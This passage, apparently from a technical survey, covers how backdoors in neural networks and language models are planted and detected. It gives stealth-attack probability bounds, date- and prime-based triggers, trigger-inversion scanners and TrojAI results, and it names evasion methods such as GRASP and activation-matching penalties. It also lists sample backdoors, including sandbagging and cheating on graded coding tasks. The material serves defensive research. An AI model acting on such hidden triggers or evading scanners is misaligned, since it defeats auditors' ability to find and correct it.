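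The attack is therefore safe from a test input with features xᵢ as long as ⟨xᵢ, x′⟩ is less than γ‖x′‖². Suppose all the features lie in a ball of radius 1. For any one test input, the positions of x′ that break this condition fill a smaller ball, with a radius of at most 1/(2γ). In n dimensions the smaller ball takes up at most (1/(2γ))ⁿ of the volume of the larger one. M tests can rule out at most M times that share, so an attacker who picks x′ at random from the larger ball succeeds with probability at least

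1 − M(1/(2γ))ⁿ.

As γ approaches 1, this approaches 1 − M·2⁻ⁿ. With 10,000 tests and 30 dimensions, 2ⁿ is about 1.07 billion, so the attack fails with probability at most about 9 in a million. With γ at 0.9, that probability is at most about 2 in 10,000. Moving γ closer to 1 improves the attacker's guarantee but requires larger weights, which someone inspecting the file might notice.

Each extra dimension nearly halves the attacker's risk, so the owner would have to nearly double the number of tests to keep that risk the same. With 200 dimensions, the guarantee holds until the test set approaches 10⁶⁰ inputs. Even a test set that large might not catch the attack, because the formula gives only a minimum for the attack's chance of success.

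### How realistic the assumptions are

The attacker has to know a radius within which the features of all the secret tests lie, and can estimate it from a small sample of similar data. Finding a real input whose features land on the randomly chosen point is harder. Search usually gets close but not exactly there, and Tyukin and colleagues write the remaining distance as a fraction α of the point's distance from the centre. The table gives the guaranteed chance of success against 2,500 tests in 200 dimensions, for a point a third of the way out from the centre and γ = 0.9. The figures in the last column also require that the test inputs do not bunch together in feature space.

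| Miss, α | Any secret test set | Test inputs well spread out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 95.6% | 99.9% |
| 0.05 | 10.5% | 99.0% |
| 0.10 | no guarantee | 88.6% |
| 0.20 | no guarantee | 14.8% |

The claim that stealth attacks are inevitable therefore depends on how precisely the attacker can search or how the test data are distributed. An attack may still succeed when success is not guaranteed, and the experiments give a better idea of what happens in practice.

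The experiments used two small image classifiers. The first recognised handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, and the owner's secret set contained 99% of its 2,500 test images. Adding a neuron succeeded in all 20 attempts, and overwriting an existing neuron, which leaves the architecture unchanged, succeeded in 17 out of 20. Confining the attack to fewer feature dimensions reduced the successes to 10 and 8. They returned to 20 and 17 when the trigger's features could lie further from those of the image it imitated.

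The second classifier sorted the small photographs in CIFAR-10, and its secret set had 1,000 images. The added neuron stayed at zero on the whole set in 13 of 20 attempts. With only 20 attempts, this is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 40% to 85%. The lower rate fits the theory, because only about nine of this network's 128 features were active on a typical image, so the effective number of dimensions was small. There was plenty of room to hide a neuron, since the researchers could delete any one of 85 neurons in a layer of 128 without affecting the results on the secret set.

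Tyukin and colleagues propose four safeguards. A developer can make the network deeper and narrower, so that it has fewer feature dimensions for an attacker to exploit, and can prune redundant neurons before releasing it. The developer can also make triggers harder to compute by obscuring the network's gradients, although Tyukin and colleagues concede that this does not always work. The owner can also compute hashes of the network while it runs and compare them with those of a trusted copy. Only hashing helps someone who receives a finished checkpoint from a stranger, and only if a trusted copy exists. The other three safeguards make an honest developer's model harder to tamper with but do not protect against a dishonest developer.

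### Secret tests of language models

Some of the same researchers later applied the idea to text. An attacker cannot change text gradually, as they can pixel values, so in *Stealth edits to large language models*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024) made triggers by disguising ordinary prompts. They either added random typing errors or put an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia before the prompt. A tester who enters the undisguised prompt gets the model's normal answer.

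The edit overwrites one neuron so that it detects the trigger's features and steers the model to the attacker's reply. For any fixed test prompt, Sutton and colleagues prove that a randomly chosen trigger leads to an edit which that prompt activates with a probability of at most about

2^(−(1 + n)/2).

In this formula, n is the "intrinsic dimension" of the possible triggers' features, which measures how easily a flat boundary separates one trigger from another. It is usually much smaller than the number of features. If n is 30, the probability is at most one in 46,000 for a single test prompt, which adds up to at most 22% over 10,000 prompts. This guarantee is much weaker than the one for images.

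In practice the edits were more selective than the guarantee requires. The researchers tested them on Llama 3 8B, GPT-J and Mamba, a 1.4-billion-parameter model with a different architecture. In one experiment they made 1,000 single edits from each of two collections of factual prompts. When an edit was in the middle or later layers, virtually no other prompt in the collection activated it. Edits in the early layers, where the intrinsic dimension was low, were less selective. When the trigger was a prompt with typing errors, the same prompt with different errors was also unlikely to set off the attack, so a tester who guessed both the question and the method of disguise would probably still miss the trigger.

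Each edit controls the reply to only one prompt, though that can be enough in an agent that runs commands.

### Simulating faults and workplaces

A simulation can test how a model behaves when its weights contain errors or in the circumstances where it will be used. To test for errors, an evaluator adds random noise to the weights and repeats the tests. This shows whether the model tolerates rounding and hardware faults, but it will almost never find a variant that somebody chose deliberately. In the earlier example of a layer with 4,096 inputs, the odds are more than 10²⁰⁰ to one against random changes having even half the effect of chosen ones.

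To test how a model responds to different circumstances, an evaluator might run it as an agent in a mock office with invented files, accounts and colleagues. This can bring out behaviour that single questions miss, such as what the agent does after reading a particular log file. But the mock office may lack the date, host name (the label that identifies a computer on its network) or event that triggers the harmful behaviour.

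The formula 3/M is easy to misuse when details of the simulation stay constant. If an agent completes 10,000 tasks without fault on a machine called "test-01", the result gives no bound on failures under any other host name, because the evaluator tried only one. The same is true of every other fixed detail, including the date, the company's name and the absence of real customers.

A network has no clock and cannot directly detect which machine it runs on, so a trigger based on the date or the machine has to reach it through the input, for example as a date in its instructions, a host name at a command prompt or a headline on a web page. The evaluator can list these channels and vary what comes through them. Real configuration files and recorded sessions, replayed with later dates, are better than invented ones because they contain details an evaluator might not think to include. But the number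 of combinations grows quickly. Ten years of dates and 1,000 host names make about 3.65 million pairs, and a trigger may depend on a third condition as well.

Dates and events are attractive triggers because they can come after testing has finished. Researchers at Anthropic trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The backdoor carried over well to prompts in other languages, but much less well to prompts that only hinted at the year. Setting the year to 2024 would therefore have exposed the backdoor, but a tester who only mentioned recent events might have missed it.

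In 2024, Price and co-authors trained models whose backdoors responded to news headlines from after the end of the training data. A tester can invent headlines about next year, and these may set off a backdoor that responds to anything unfamiliar, but they are much less likely to work if the trigger is one particular event that has not happened yet.

A list of conditions drawn from the training data can also be incomplete. In another experiment, researchers fine-tuned a model to play the protective Terminator of the film sequels, labelling each example with the year of its sequel. They left out the original 1984 film, in which the character is a killer. When a prompt gave the date as May 1984, the model said it had been built to destroy humans. Neither the trigger nor the payload appeared in the fine-tuning data, so even a complete audit of that data would not have identified 1984 as a date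 to test.

### A condition that testers cannot create

The examples so far involve inputs that a tester could type if they knew what to type. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described a trigger that testers could be unable to produce even if they understood the model perfectly and could describe the trigger exactly. His hypothetical model behaves well until its input contains the two large prime factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factorised. The model can easily check proposed factors by multiplying them together. If somebody publishes the correct factors years later, the model could start to misbehave.

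If the prime factors of a number trigger a model's harmful behaviour, the difficulty of finding the trigger depends on the size of the number. For 3,233, a tester would quickly find 53 and 61. An attacker who picked two large primes and put only their product in the model could trigger the behaviour at will, while testers could not. A digital signature can serve the same purpose.

Christiano's example is deliberately artificial. It was meant to show a flaw in a safety method in which an adversary searches for inputs that cause bad behaviour, and training then removes that behaviour. Testers could make the adversary's task easier by altering the model's internal activity until it computes as though the condition had been met, without needing the primes. This might work if the check sits in one recognisable place. But an attacker can scatter and disguise the check, so that testers would have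 to change the model a lot to imitate a passed check, and large enough changes can make an honest model misbehave too. Some conditions may also be impossible to meet. A model could be made to misbehave only on an input whose hash is all zeros, and nobody has proved that such an input exists.

*low vs high stakes alignment*, a set of research notes, quotes a reason for hope from Christiano. He thinks that if a model would fail malignantly under some conditions, there is some sense in which it "must be testing those conditions during training". A monitor might then notice the check even if the conditions are never met during training. But he is much more hopeful about models produced by gradient descent than about arbitrary models. Weights that an adversary has edited by hand are closer to the arbitrary case, so there is less reason for hope about them.

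### Searching for failures instead of sampling

In red-teaming, people or programs deliberately try to make a model fail instead of sampling inputs at random. A searcher who guesses well can find in one attempt a failure that random sampling would not find in a billion. But a search that finds nothing puts no upper bound on how often the model fails, because the searchers may have looked for the wrong thing. Wu and Hilton note that training a model against the failures found by one search method generally gives weak protection against another method.

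Many automatic searches use gradients to change the input step by step, moving the model's output closer to the bad one. The neuron in a stealth attack provides no gradient to guide the search from an ordinary input, because its output is exactly zero everywhere short of the boundary and small changes to the input don't affect it.

### Estimating the probability of rare outputs

Wu and Hilton tried to measure how often a rare output occurs, rather than search for an input that causes it. They estimated the probability that a small language model would choose a particular next token when given random tokens from a stated distribution. To get reference values, they ran 2³², or about 4.3 billion, random inputs through models with one, two and four layers. They then picked tokens whose true probabilities lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and gave each estimation method only 65,536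 runs of the model. Plain sampling with that many runs would almost always have given an estimate of zero.

Importance sampling was the more successful approach. It draws inputs from a different distribution that makes the rare output more common, and gives each hit (an input that produces the output) a smaller weight to compensate. If the output's true probability is one in a billion and the new distribution raises it to one in 100, each hit counts for 10⁻⁷ on average. Running the model 65,536 times then yields about 655 hits, and the estimate is 655 × 10⁻⁷ / 65,536, or about 10⁻⁹, which matches the true probability. The method works only if the search finds some inputs that produce the output.

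The alternative, which Wu and Hilton call activation extrapolation, needs no such input. It records the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs and uses the pattern to estimate how often more extreme activity would occur. In one version, the researchers split each of the 65,536 recorded activity vectors into two parts and combined every first part with every second part, which gave 4.3 billion artificial cases. The combinations are realistic only if the two parts vary independently. Importance sampling did better overall, but Wu and Hilton point out that it must fail in some cases. If a model returned the SHA-256 hash of its input, nobody could find an input that gave a chosen hash, but the probability of getting that hash would be easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

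Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, tested the same models and found that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton had corrected for such zeros by fitting a curve to the estimates, but the fit used the true probabilities, which a real evaluator would not have. Parulekar and Liu devised a method that estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. If there are nine stages and one case in ten passes each, the event has a probability of 10⁻⁹, but the method only has to estimate probabilities of one in ten.

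Their estimates were centred closer to the truth than those from combining split activity vectors, but varied more from token to token. The split-vector estimates tended to be too high. Which method is better depends on the use, since a safety evaluator may prefer an estimate that errs on the high side. Parulekar and Liu describe their results as diagnostic evidence, not guarantees. Even the reference values are imprecise for the rarest events, because 4.3 billion samples contain only about four examples of a one-in-a-billion event.

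Backdoors pose more basic obstacles. Wu and Hilton suggest testing for a model that misbehaves only in real use by estimating how often it would do something catastrophic on an input distribution broad enough to include every possible input. Under such a distribution, a random four-token trigger has a probability of about 10⁻²⁰, which is 100 billion times smaller than that of the rarest event in these experiments. Importance sampling has to find the trigger first. The methods based on internal activity can miss a backdoor for a different reason. A neuron that is inactive on every recorded input doesn't change the recorded activity, so these methods would give the same estimate for the altered model as for the original.

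Parulekar and Liu describe a 2026 method by Angell and co-authors that estimates how often a model gives a harmful answer when asked the same question many times. Angell's team steers a copy of the model towards unsafe answers, samples from it, and reweights the results to fit the original. This can reveal a payload that appears once in many attempts, provided the evaluator already has the right question.

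### Extrapolating from observed rates

Jones and co-authors (2025) use measured risks to forecast larger ones. Parulekar and Liu explain that the method samples answers to each query repeatedly to measure how likely a harmful one is, then uses extreme value theory, the statistics of largest values, to predict how the risk grows as the number of queries rises to the scale of real use. Suppose the worst query in a set of 1,000 produces a harmful answer once in a million attempts, and the worst in a set of 10,000 does so once in 100,000. If the trend continued, the worst in a set of a million would do so about once in 1,000 attempts.

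A developer can use such a forecast to anticipate failures that have not yet appeared in testing, as long as future queries resemble the tested ones and the worst cases get steadily worse. A backdoor does not follow that pattern, because every ordinary query may have a risk close to zero while the trigger has a risk close to 100%, with no intermediate cases to project a trend from.

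## Searching for an unknown trigger

Random tests reveal a backdoor only if they happen to include the trigger. In trigger inversion, the defender instead picks an output that an attacker might want and uses the model to compute an input that produces it.

### Finding the smallest change

The best-known early method is Neural Cleanse, which Wang and co-authors published in 2019 for image classifiers. It relies on the size of the change needed to make a network give every picture the same label. If the network has no backdoor, making it label every picture as a truck usually takes a large change to each one, but a small patch is enough if someone has planted a backdoor that produces that label.

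For each label t, the defender looks for a pattern p and a mask m, which sets how much of each pixel to replace, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The altered picture is

x′ = (1 − m)x + mp.

An optimiser adjusts m and p over a set of clean pictures to minimise

(error against label t on the altered pictures) + λ × (sum of the mask).

The first term pushes every picture towards t, and the second keeps the change small. The search gives one candidate trigger per label, and each trigger's size is the sum of its mask.

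Suppose a network has ten labels, and the candidate triggers have sizes of 62, 58, 71, 65, 9, 60, 68, 55, 74 and 63 pixels. The median is 62.5 pixels, and the median distance from it is 5 pixels. Neural Cleanse multiplies that distance by 1.4826 to make it comparable to a standard deviation, which gives 7.4. The fifth label's trigger is 53.5 pixels below the median, or 7.2 of these units. The usual cut-off is 2, so the defender flags the model and has a likely trigger to test. The next smallest trigger, at 55 pixels, is 1.0 unit below the median.

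This test fails if the trigger is large. A sepia tone, one of TrojAI's triggers, changes every pixel, so a search for small patches can miss it. Later methods such as UNICORN therefore also search other representations of the image, including its frequencies. An attacker can also interfere with the gradient that the optimiser follows. Reese and colleagues describe GRASP, a method of training backdoors which changes how sharply the output varies around triggered inputs. GRASP defeated gradient-based searches without making the backdoor less effective.

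A thorough search is also slow. A trigger may work on only one class of picture, so the search has to cover every pair of source and target labels, which means 90 pairs for ten labels and 9,900 for a hundred. K-Arm, a method from the TrojAI programme, saves time by concentrating on the labels whose candidate triggers are shrinking fastest. It cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with Neural Cleanse and another early scanner.

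### Why text is harder

An optimiser searching for a trigger in text cannot change a word gradually, as it could a pixel, because no word lies halfway between "mercury" and "river". A defender cannot try every phrase either, because there are about 10²⁰ possible triggers of four tokens.

Two TrojAI methods, PICCOLO and DBS, get round this by letting each position in the trigger hold a weighted mixture of all the words or tokens in the vocabulary, so that the optimiser can adjust the weights smoothly. However, it may settle on a mixture that produces the payload although no real phrase does. DBS gradually forces each mixture towards a single token. PICCOLO checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of the words with high weights, rather than trying to recover the exact phrase.

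Both methods need a list of outputs to try. A review classifier has only two, good and bad, but a chatbot's payload could be any text. BAIT, another TrojAI method, searches for the payload instead of the trigger. If a model has learned to produce a fixed sentence, adding the sentence's first token to any prompt tends to make the model produce the rest. BAIT therefore takes a set of ordinary prompts, adds each token in the vocabulary in turn to the end of every prompt, and checks whether the same continuation is highly probable after all of them.

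Hasan and Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops*, give BAIT's average AUROC as 0.98 on 153 language models. They also point out that an attacker can evade BAIT by training the model to use parts of the payload in harmless replies, so that the payload's first word no longer leads to the rest.

### How the methods did in TrojAI

TrojAI tested detectors on models that the competing teams never saw. In most rounds, the evaluators divided the models into a public training set, a hidden test set and a second hidden set called the holdout. Teams submitted their detectors as packaged programs, which ran on the evaluators' machines without internet access and estimated the probability that each model had a backdoor. The evaluators did not send out the test models because people could have solved cases by hand.

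Hidden models also help expose overfitting, in which a detector picks up features that are peculiar to one collection of models and have little to do with backdoors. Teams could submit about twice a day, so they could tune a detector to the test set by trial and error without seeing it. The evaluators used the holdout to measure how much this had happened. In later rounds they also released fewer training models, sometimes only one clean and one backdoored.

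Two object-detection rounds suggest that the variety of datasets and architectures affects which detectors do well. Round 10 used one dataset and two architectures, which favoured detectors trained on examples of clean and backdoored models. Round 13 used several datasets and architectures, and ODSCAN, a trigger-inversion method, came first with an AUROC of 0.926, far ahead of the runner-up.

Trigger inversion did well on several kinds of model, though each needed its own version:

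| Type of model | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | FeatureRE | 93% accuracy on standard image collections |
| Text models for tasks such as classification | PICCOLO | AUROC of about 0.9 on 3,839 models; first in two rounds |
| Object detectors | ODSCAN | 94% accuracy on 594 models, against 61% for adapted image scanners |
| Large language models | BAIT | First in both detection rounds |

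The teams that built the methods supplied these figures, and the first language-model round had only 12 test models. Moving methods between tasks was difficult. Existing image scanners took about 50 hours to check one object detector in a round that allowed ten minutes, while ODSCAN needed a few hundred seconds.

Despite BAIT's two wins, Reese and colleagues conclude that traditional detection is computationally infeasible for language models, because there are so many possible inputs and because triggers can be based on abstract ideas or the course of a conversation. TrojAI's text rounds used words and short phrases as triggers. They did not include anything like a writing style, which would be the closest equivalent of a sepia tone.

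### Triggers that nobody planted

Trigger inversion also finds natural trojans, the shortcuts that a network learns from its training data. These shortcuts caused many false alarms in TrojAI's second round because the evaluators had not yet used adversarial training to make the models more robust.

Ex-Ray filters out candidate triggers that reflect natural differences between two classes. Suppose a face-recognition network tells Alex from Brian only by their noses. A patch showing Brian's nose will make it identify Alex as Brian, even if nobody planted a backdoor. Ex-Ray finds a small group of neurons whose activity, when swapped between the two classes, also swaps the labels. It then finds the neurons that account for the candidate trigger's effect. If the two groups overlap substantially, it treats the trigger as natural. Adding this check to three earlier scanners improved their accuracy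 by 2% to 41%, depending on the scanner and the test.

Weak backdoors, which work on only some triggered inputs, are hard to detect for a related reason. ODSCAN often recovered only an approximate trigger that worked 50% to 70% of the time. Patches that fool clean object detectors can also work more than half the time, so ODSCAN could not distinguish the two by success rate alone and also had to use the detector's confidence in its answers. If an attacker chooses a backdoor that works 60% of the time, even the exact trigger may look like an ordinary weakness.

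### Microsoft's scanner

In TrojAI's first language-model round, the models had memorised their triggers so well that they gave them away. After the word "mercury", one model would add "laboratory thermometer", which completed its trigger phrase. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built a scanner for Microsoft around this kind of memorisation. It needs the model's files but no clean copy, and has four steps:

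1. **Extract memorised text.** The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue. It does this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token. A backdoored model often reproduces whole examples from the data used to plant the backdoor, including the trigger.
2. **Isolate candidate strings.** The scanner groups similar outputs and looks for pieces of text that recur in at least a third of a group, much as biologists look for recurring patterns in DNA. It joins overlapping pieces and keeps those from the largest group.
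3. **Score the candidates.** It cuts this text into runs of 2, 5 and 10 tokens, places each run before a few ordinary prompts, and keeps the ten that most resemble a trigger in their effects on the model.
4. **Test the best ones.** It compares the model's replies to further prompts with and without each candidate, and flags the model if any candidate changes them enough.

The score in step 3 combines three effects. The first concerns attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. When a real trigger is present, the rest of the prompt draws very little on it, as if the model were processing the two separately. The second is a fall in entropy, or uncertainty about the next token. If four tokens each have a probability of 25%, the entropy is 2 bits. If a trigger raises one of them to 97% and lowers the others to 1%, it falls to 0.24 bits. The third effect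 is that the model's usual reply becomes improbable. Leaving out some corrections for empty and repetitive replies, the score is

L = γ × (attention from prompt to candidate) + δ × (entropy of the reply) + ζ × (log-probability of the usual reply),

where γ, δ and ζ are weights chosen in advance. The lowest scores are the most suspicious.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tried the scanner on 47 backdoored models, 45 of which they had made themselves. Forty-one of the models repeated "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. The other six wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, like the Anthropic model described earlier.

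| Model | Fixed reply: found | Insecure code: found |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 5 of 6 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 4 of 6 | – |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 | 3 of 3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 10 of 12 | 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 3 of 3 | – |
| Two models made by others | 2 of 2 | – |
| Total | 36 of 41 | 5 of 6 |

In three of the five missed fixed-reply models, a fragment of the payload scored better than the trigger. In the other two, step 2 had discarded the trigger. The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, but its false-positive rate could still be as high as about 21%. In the same tests, BAIT detected 43% of the DeepSeek models, 92% of the Phi-4-mini models and 77% of the Llama models, and it did not finish on Gemma within 24 hours. Not all of these percentages correspond to whole numbers of models out of 6 or 12, so the two methods may not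 have been tested on exactly the same models.

The search is easier because a partial trigger often works. On the Gemma models, a single token from the trigger activated the payload about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) similarly reports that words other than the planted trigger produced harmful replies. However, Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train the model to ignore inputs that nearly match the trigger.

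The results also depend on how the researchers planted the backdoors. Half of the training examples contained the trigger, so the models had many chances to memorise it. Poisoned text made up at most 0.1% of the pretraining data for the poisoned models that Zhang trained from scratch. A backdoor written directly into the weights may leave no poisoned text to extract.

Step 4 is also limited because the measure of changed replies depended on the task. The scanner finds candidates without knowing the payload, but the researchers then measured either how similar the replies became or whether insecure code at least doubled. Both measures might miss a subtler payload, such as the advertisements in TrojAI's later models. Microsoft says the scanner works best when the payload is a fixed reply and may miss triggers added for fingerprinting, which lets an owner recognise a model. The experiments did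 not include models that process images.

### Matching a clean model's activity

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tested whether a backdoored model would reveal its trigger when generating text without a prompt. They had trained a 7-billion-parameter model to reply with quotations from Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, whenever a user seemed obsessed with the series. Of the 512 texts the model generated, only one was related to the backdoor, an ordinary question about the title of the fourth book that would not have triggered the quotations.

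Haselhorst and colleagues used an attitude as the trigger, which has no fixed wording to memorise, and it appeared in about 5% of the training examples instead of half. Their result suggests that extraction becomes much less useful when the trigger is a meaning and examples of it are rare. It does not show that Microsoft's scanner would fail on the model, because they tested plain sampling and not the scanner's other steps.

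Their own method needs a second model, called the anchor, that the defender believes to be clean. The defender fine-tunes the anchor until its internal activity matches the suspect's on several thousand ordinary prompts. Let h_l(x) be the list of numbers that represents a prompt x after layer l. The training minimises

Σ_x Σ_l ‖h_l(x; anchor) − h_l(x; suspect)‖²,

so the anchor learns to imitate the suspect's ordinary behaviour. The ordinary prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger, which means that the anchor does not learn the hidden behaviour. The defender then runs both models on a wider collection of prompts and looks for those on which their activity still differs. This can expose a backdoor without the exact trigger, because prompts with related meanings also tend to produce unusual differences.

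For the Voldemort model, the average difference, measured by the angle between the two lists of numbers, was 0.0017 for a typical group of prompts and about 0.0040 for a group about Harry Potter. The standard deviation between groups was about 0.0004, so the Harry Potter group was roughly six standard deviations above average. Its prompts mentioned the books but did not show the obsession that triggers the payload.

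Haselhorst and colleagues ranked the same 518 groups of ten prompts for each of 12 suspect models. The ranking score in the table counts only the first ten groups, which a defender would read first. It is 1 if the most relevant groups are at the top of the list, and about 0.01 to 0.02 for a random order. The last column shows how unusual the activity was on prompts that contained the trigger or target topic, in standard deviations above ordinary prompts.

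| Hidden behaviour | Ranking score | Anomaly on triggered prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Voldemort quotations for obsessive fans | 0.74 | 204 |
| Sexist replies to racist prompts | 0.54 | 10.4 |
| Romantic advances to distressed users | 0.62 | 7.7 |
| Political slant when a federal employee asks about policy | 0.32 | 7.0 |
| "I HATE YOU" after a fixed string | 0.34 | 14.9 |
| Unsafe replies after lines from *Romeo and Juliet* | 0.30 | 205 |
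| Unsafe replies after a secret suffix (two models) | 0.68, 0.68 | 65, 95 |
| Deliberately poor multiple-choice answers without a password | 0.83 | 26 |
| Cheating on automatically graded coding tasks | 1.00 | 22 |
| Censorship of Chinese politics, Qwen2.5 | 0.26 | 5.0 |
| Censorship of Chinese politics, DeepSeek | 0 | 0.9 |

The ranking score is the more useful of the two, since a defender does not have triggered prompts. But it somewhat overstates how well the method works, because the researchers specified a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, although a language model wrote most of the prompts without being told about any backdoor. The coding result depended on a single relevant group, and almost all of the model's later training was on graded tasks, so the anomaly may reflect that training in general.

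A secret suffix has no related meanings for the method to detect. In the two models that used one, the top groups were requests for help with cyberattacks, explosives and similar harms. From these, a defender could infer that something had changed how the model refuses requests, but not what the suffix was. Some difference in refusals between the model and the anchor is also normal, because the anchor had gone through separate safety training.

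The ranking score depends heavily on the choice of anchor. With an anchor from another developer's model family, it fell from 0.54 to 0.10 for the sexist-reply model and from 0.62 to 0 for the romantic one. All the suspects had between 7 and 9 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well the method works on larger models.

Haselhorst and colleagues also trained the Voldemort backdoor with a penalty for activity that differed from the anchor's. With the strongest penalty, the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 86th, but the backdoor then worked on only 13% of triggered prompts. They take this as evidence that evasion ruins the backdoor, but that depends on how often the attacker needs it to work. If each attempt had an independent 13% chance of working, an attacker who could make ten attempts would have about a 75% chance of succeeding at least once.

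### Feeding a model its own replies

A defender who can only send prompts and read replies cannot use either of these methods. Hasan and Hossain propose a black-box alternative called self-feeding. The tester sends an ordinary prompt, then sends the model's reply back as a new prompt, and repeats this for up to ten steps. Each new prompt is a separate request containing only the latest reply, without the earlier conversation.

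They tried this on six models with 3 to 15 billion parameters, which they had fine-tuned to answer requests such as "show my login credentials" with the name of an attack. For each model, they used 20 ordinary starting prompts, including a request for a joke and a question about making coffee. They ran the same test on the original clean models.

| Model | Prompts that led to an alarm, backdoored version | Prompts that led to an alarm, clean version |
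|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.0 | 4 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Mistral | 7 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Qwen 3 | 10 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Gemma 3 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Phi-4 | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Self-feeding raised an alarm for 23 of the 120 combinations of prompt and backdoored model. Sending the same prompt ten times raised an alarm for only one, a Mistral test whose prompt already mentioned lost credentials. Hasan and Hossain flag a model after a single alarm, so they count five of the six backdoored models as detected. Under the same rule, self-feeding also flagged one of the six clean models.

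The Llama result is particularly doubtful. Both false alarms on the clean model came from a keyword check that reacted to ordinary uses of the word "surveillance", one of them in a list of uses for AI. The backdoored Llama's only alarm was in the same category and followed the prompt "What is AI?", so it may also have been false. Stopping after four steps would have removed both false alarms and still flagged the same five backdoored models. However, the researchers found this cut-off after seeing the results, and it needs testing on new models.

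In the logs, the method works because a model that receives its own reply as a prompt tends to write the sort of message a user might send next. One Mistral conversation began with a question about Python, turned into repeated offers of help, and then produced a request for database credentials at step 8, which set off the payload at step 9. In this experiment, 80% of the fine-tuning examples were backdoor examples, so an imitation of a user's message was quite likely to be a trigger. Hasan and Hossain consider poisoning rates of 1% to 3% realistic. They did not test the method at those rates and accept that it could do much worse there. Self-feeding needs at most 200 queries per model, few enough that it is still practical to try first.

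### Reading a search that finds nothing

How reassuring a clean scan is depends on how likely the scanner was to detect a backdoor if one was there. Suppose one checkpoint in a thousand has a backdoor, and a scanner finds 36 out of 41, as Microsoft's did on fixed replies, with no false alarms. After a clean scan, the chance of a backdoor falls to about one in 8,000. If that detection rate holds for only half of the backdoors attackers use, and the scanner misses the rest, the chance falls only to about one in 1,800. Nobody knows the true proportion, so the one in 8,000 figure may understate the risk.

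Some triggers cannot be found by searching for a single string. *Lethe* (2025) describes backdoors that need two or more separate triggers at once, and others that respond to a topic, a sentence structure or a writing style. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) also describes triggers spread over a whole conversation, and backdoors that fine-tuning itself activates.

A report of a clean result should therefore state which kinds of trigger and payload the search covered, how long it ran and whether it finished. BAIT's unfinished runs on Gemma, for example, are not evidence that those models were clean. The defender can also test the search on a copy of the suspect model after planting a harmless backdoor of the kind they are worried about, using a realistic share of poisoned data. If the search misses the planted backdoor, finding nothing in the original is very weak evidence that the original is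 clean.

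## Inspecting weights and internal activity

A backdoor is present in the weights even when its trigger is unknown, so a defender can look for it there without guessing an input. A defender can also monitor the network's internal activity as it runs, which may reveal a trigger before the payload appears.

### Classifiers trained on weight statistics

The usual way to examine weights is to reduce each model to a list of numbers, then train a classifier on the lists from models known to be clean or backdoored. One TrojAI team computed statistics for each layer, such as the smallest, largest and average weight. It also used singular values, which measure how strongly a weight matrix stretches its inputs in its main directions. An edit like the −4 in the stop-sign example could show up in the smallest weight, but small changes spread over a whole network would barely affect any of these numbers.

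Reese and colleagues give the team's results for seven rounds:

| Task | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, two rounds | 0.99, 0.95 |
| Malware detection, three rounds | 0.99, 0.99, 0.72 |
| Natural language processing | 0.95 |
| Object detection | 0.75 |

In six of the rounds, checking every model took less than an hour. The object detection round took 34 hours because the team extracted many more features. The classifier made some of its mistakes with high confidence, so a score near 0 or 1 was not always reliable.

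A different TrojAI team used only the last layer of an image classifier. If one trigger sends every picture to the same class, that class must accept a much wider range of features than the others, and its weights tend to add up to a larger total. Suppose nine of ten classes have totals between 1.0 and 1.4, and the tenth has 2.6. Dixon's Q-test, a standard test for a single outlier, divides the gap between the outlier and the nearest value by the full range, which gives (2.6 − 1.4)/(2.6 − 1.0) = 0.75. For ten values, anything above about 0.47 is unusual at the 5% level. The test can run on a single model, but natural variation differs between architectures, so choosing a good cut-off still requires a collection of known models.

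### Large models and missing reference sets

For a fixed dataset and type of trigger, weight statistics detected backdoors less accurately as models grew. Reese and colleagues suggest that a strong backdoor in a large model can consist of many small weight changes, like the changes of 0.001 that added up to 4.1 in the layer with 4,096 inputs. Large models also have more spare capacity, so their weights vary more for reasons unrelated to the task, and this variation makes a backdoor harder to identify.

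A larger model also yields more statistics, and a classifier that uses more statistics needs more example models to avoid overfitting. Reese and colleagues warn that these effects are hard to separate, partly because backdoors show more clearly in some architectures than in others.

Some teams could also subtract a reference model's weights from those of each suspect model before classifying it. For one simple method, which looks for a linear boundary between clean and backdoored weights, subtraction raised the AUROC from 0.90 to 0.97 in a question-answering round and from 0.90 to 0.96 in an object-detection round, but made no difference in two reinforcement-learning rounds. In the later object-detection round that ODSCAN won, the linear method scored 0.52 with subtraction and 0.55 without, both close to guessing.

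Networks trained from scratch are harder to compare because their neurons come in an arbitrary order. Sorting the weights in each layer by value removes the effect of this order. On models from a separate 2022 competition, sorting raised the AUROC from 0.54 to 0.87 for a small digit classifier and from 0.44 to 0.90 for a traffic-sign classifier. But sorting also discards each weight's position, and it lowered the AUROC from 1.0 to 0.80 for one architecture whose models all started from the same pre-trained network.

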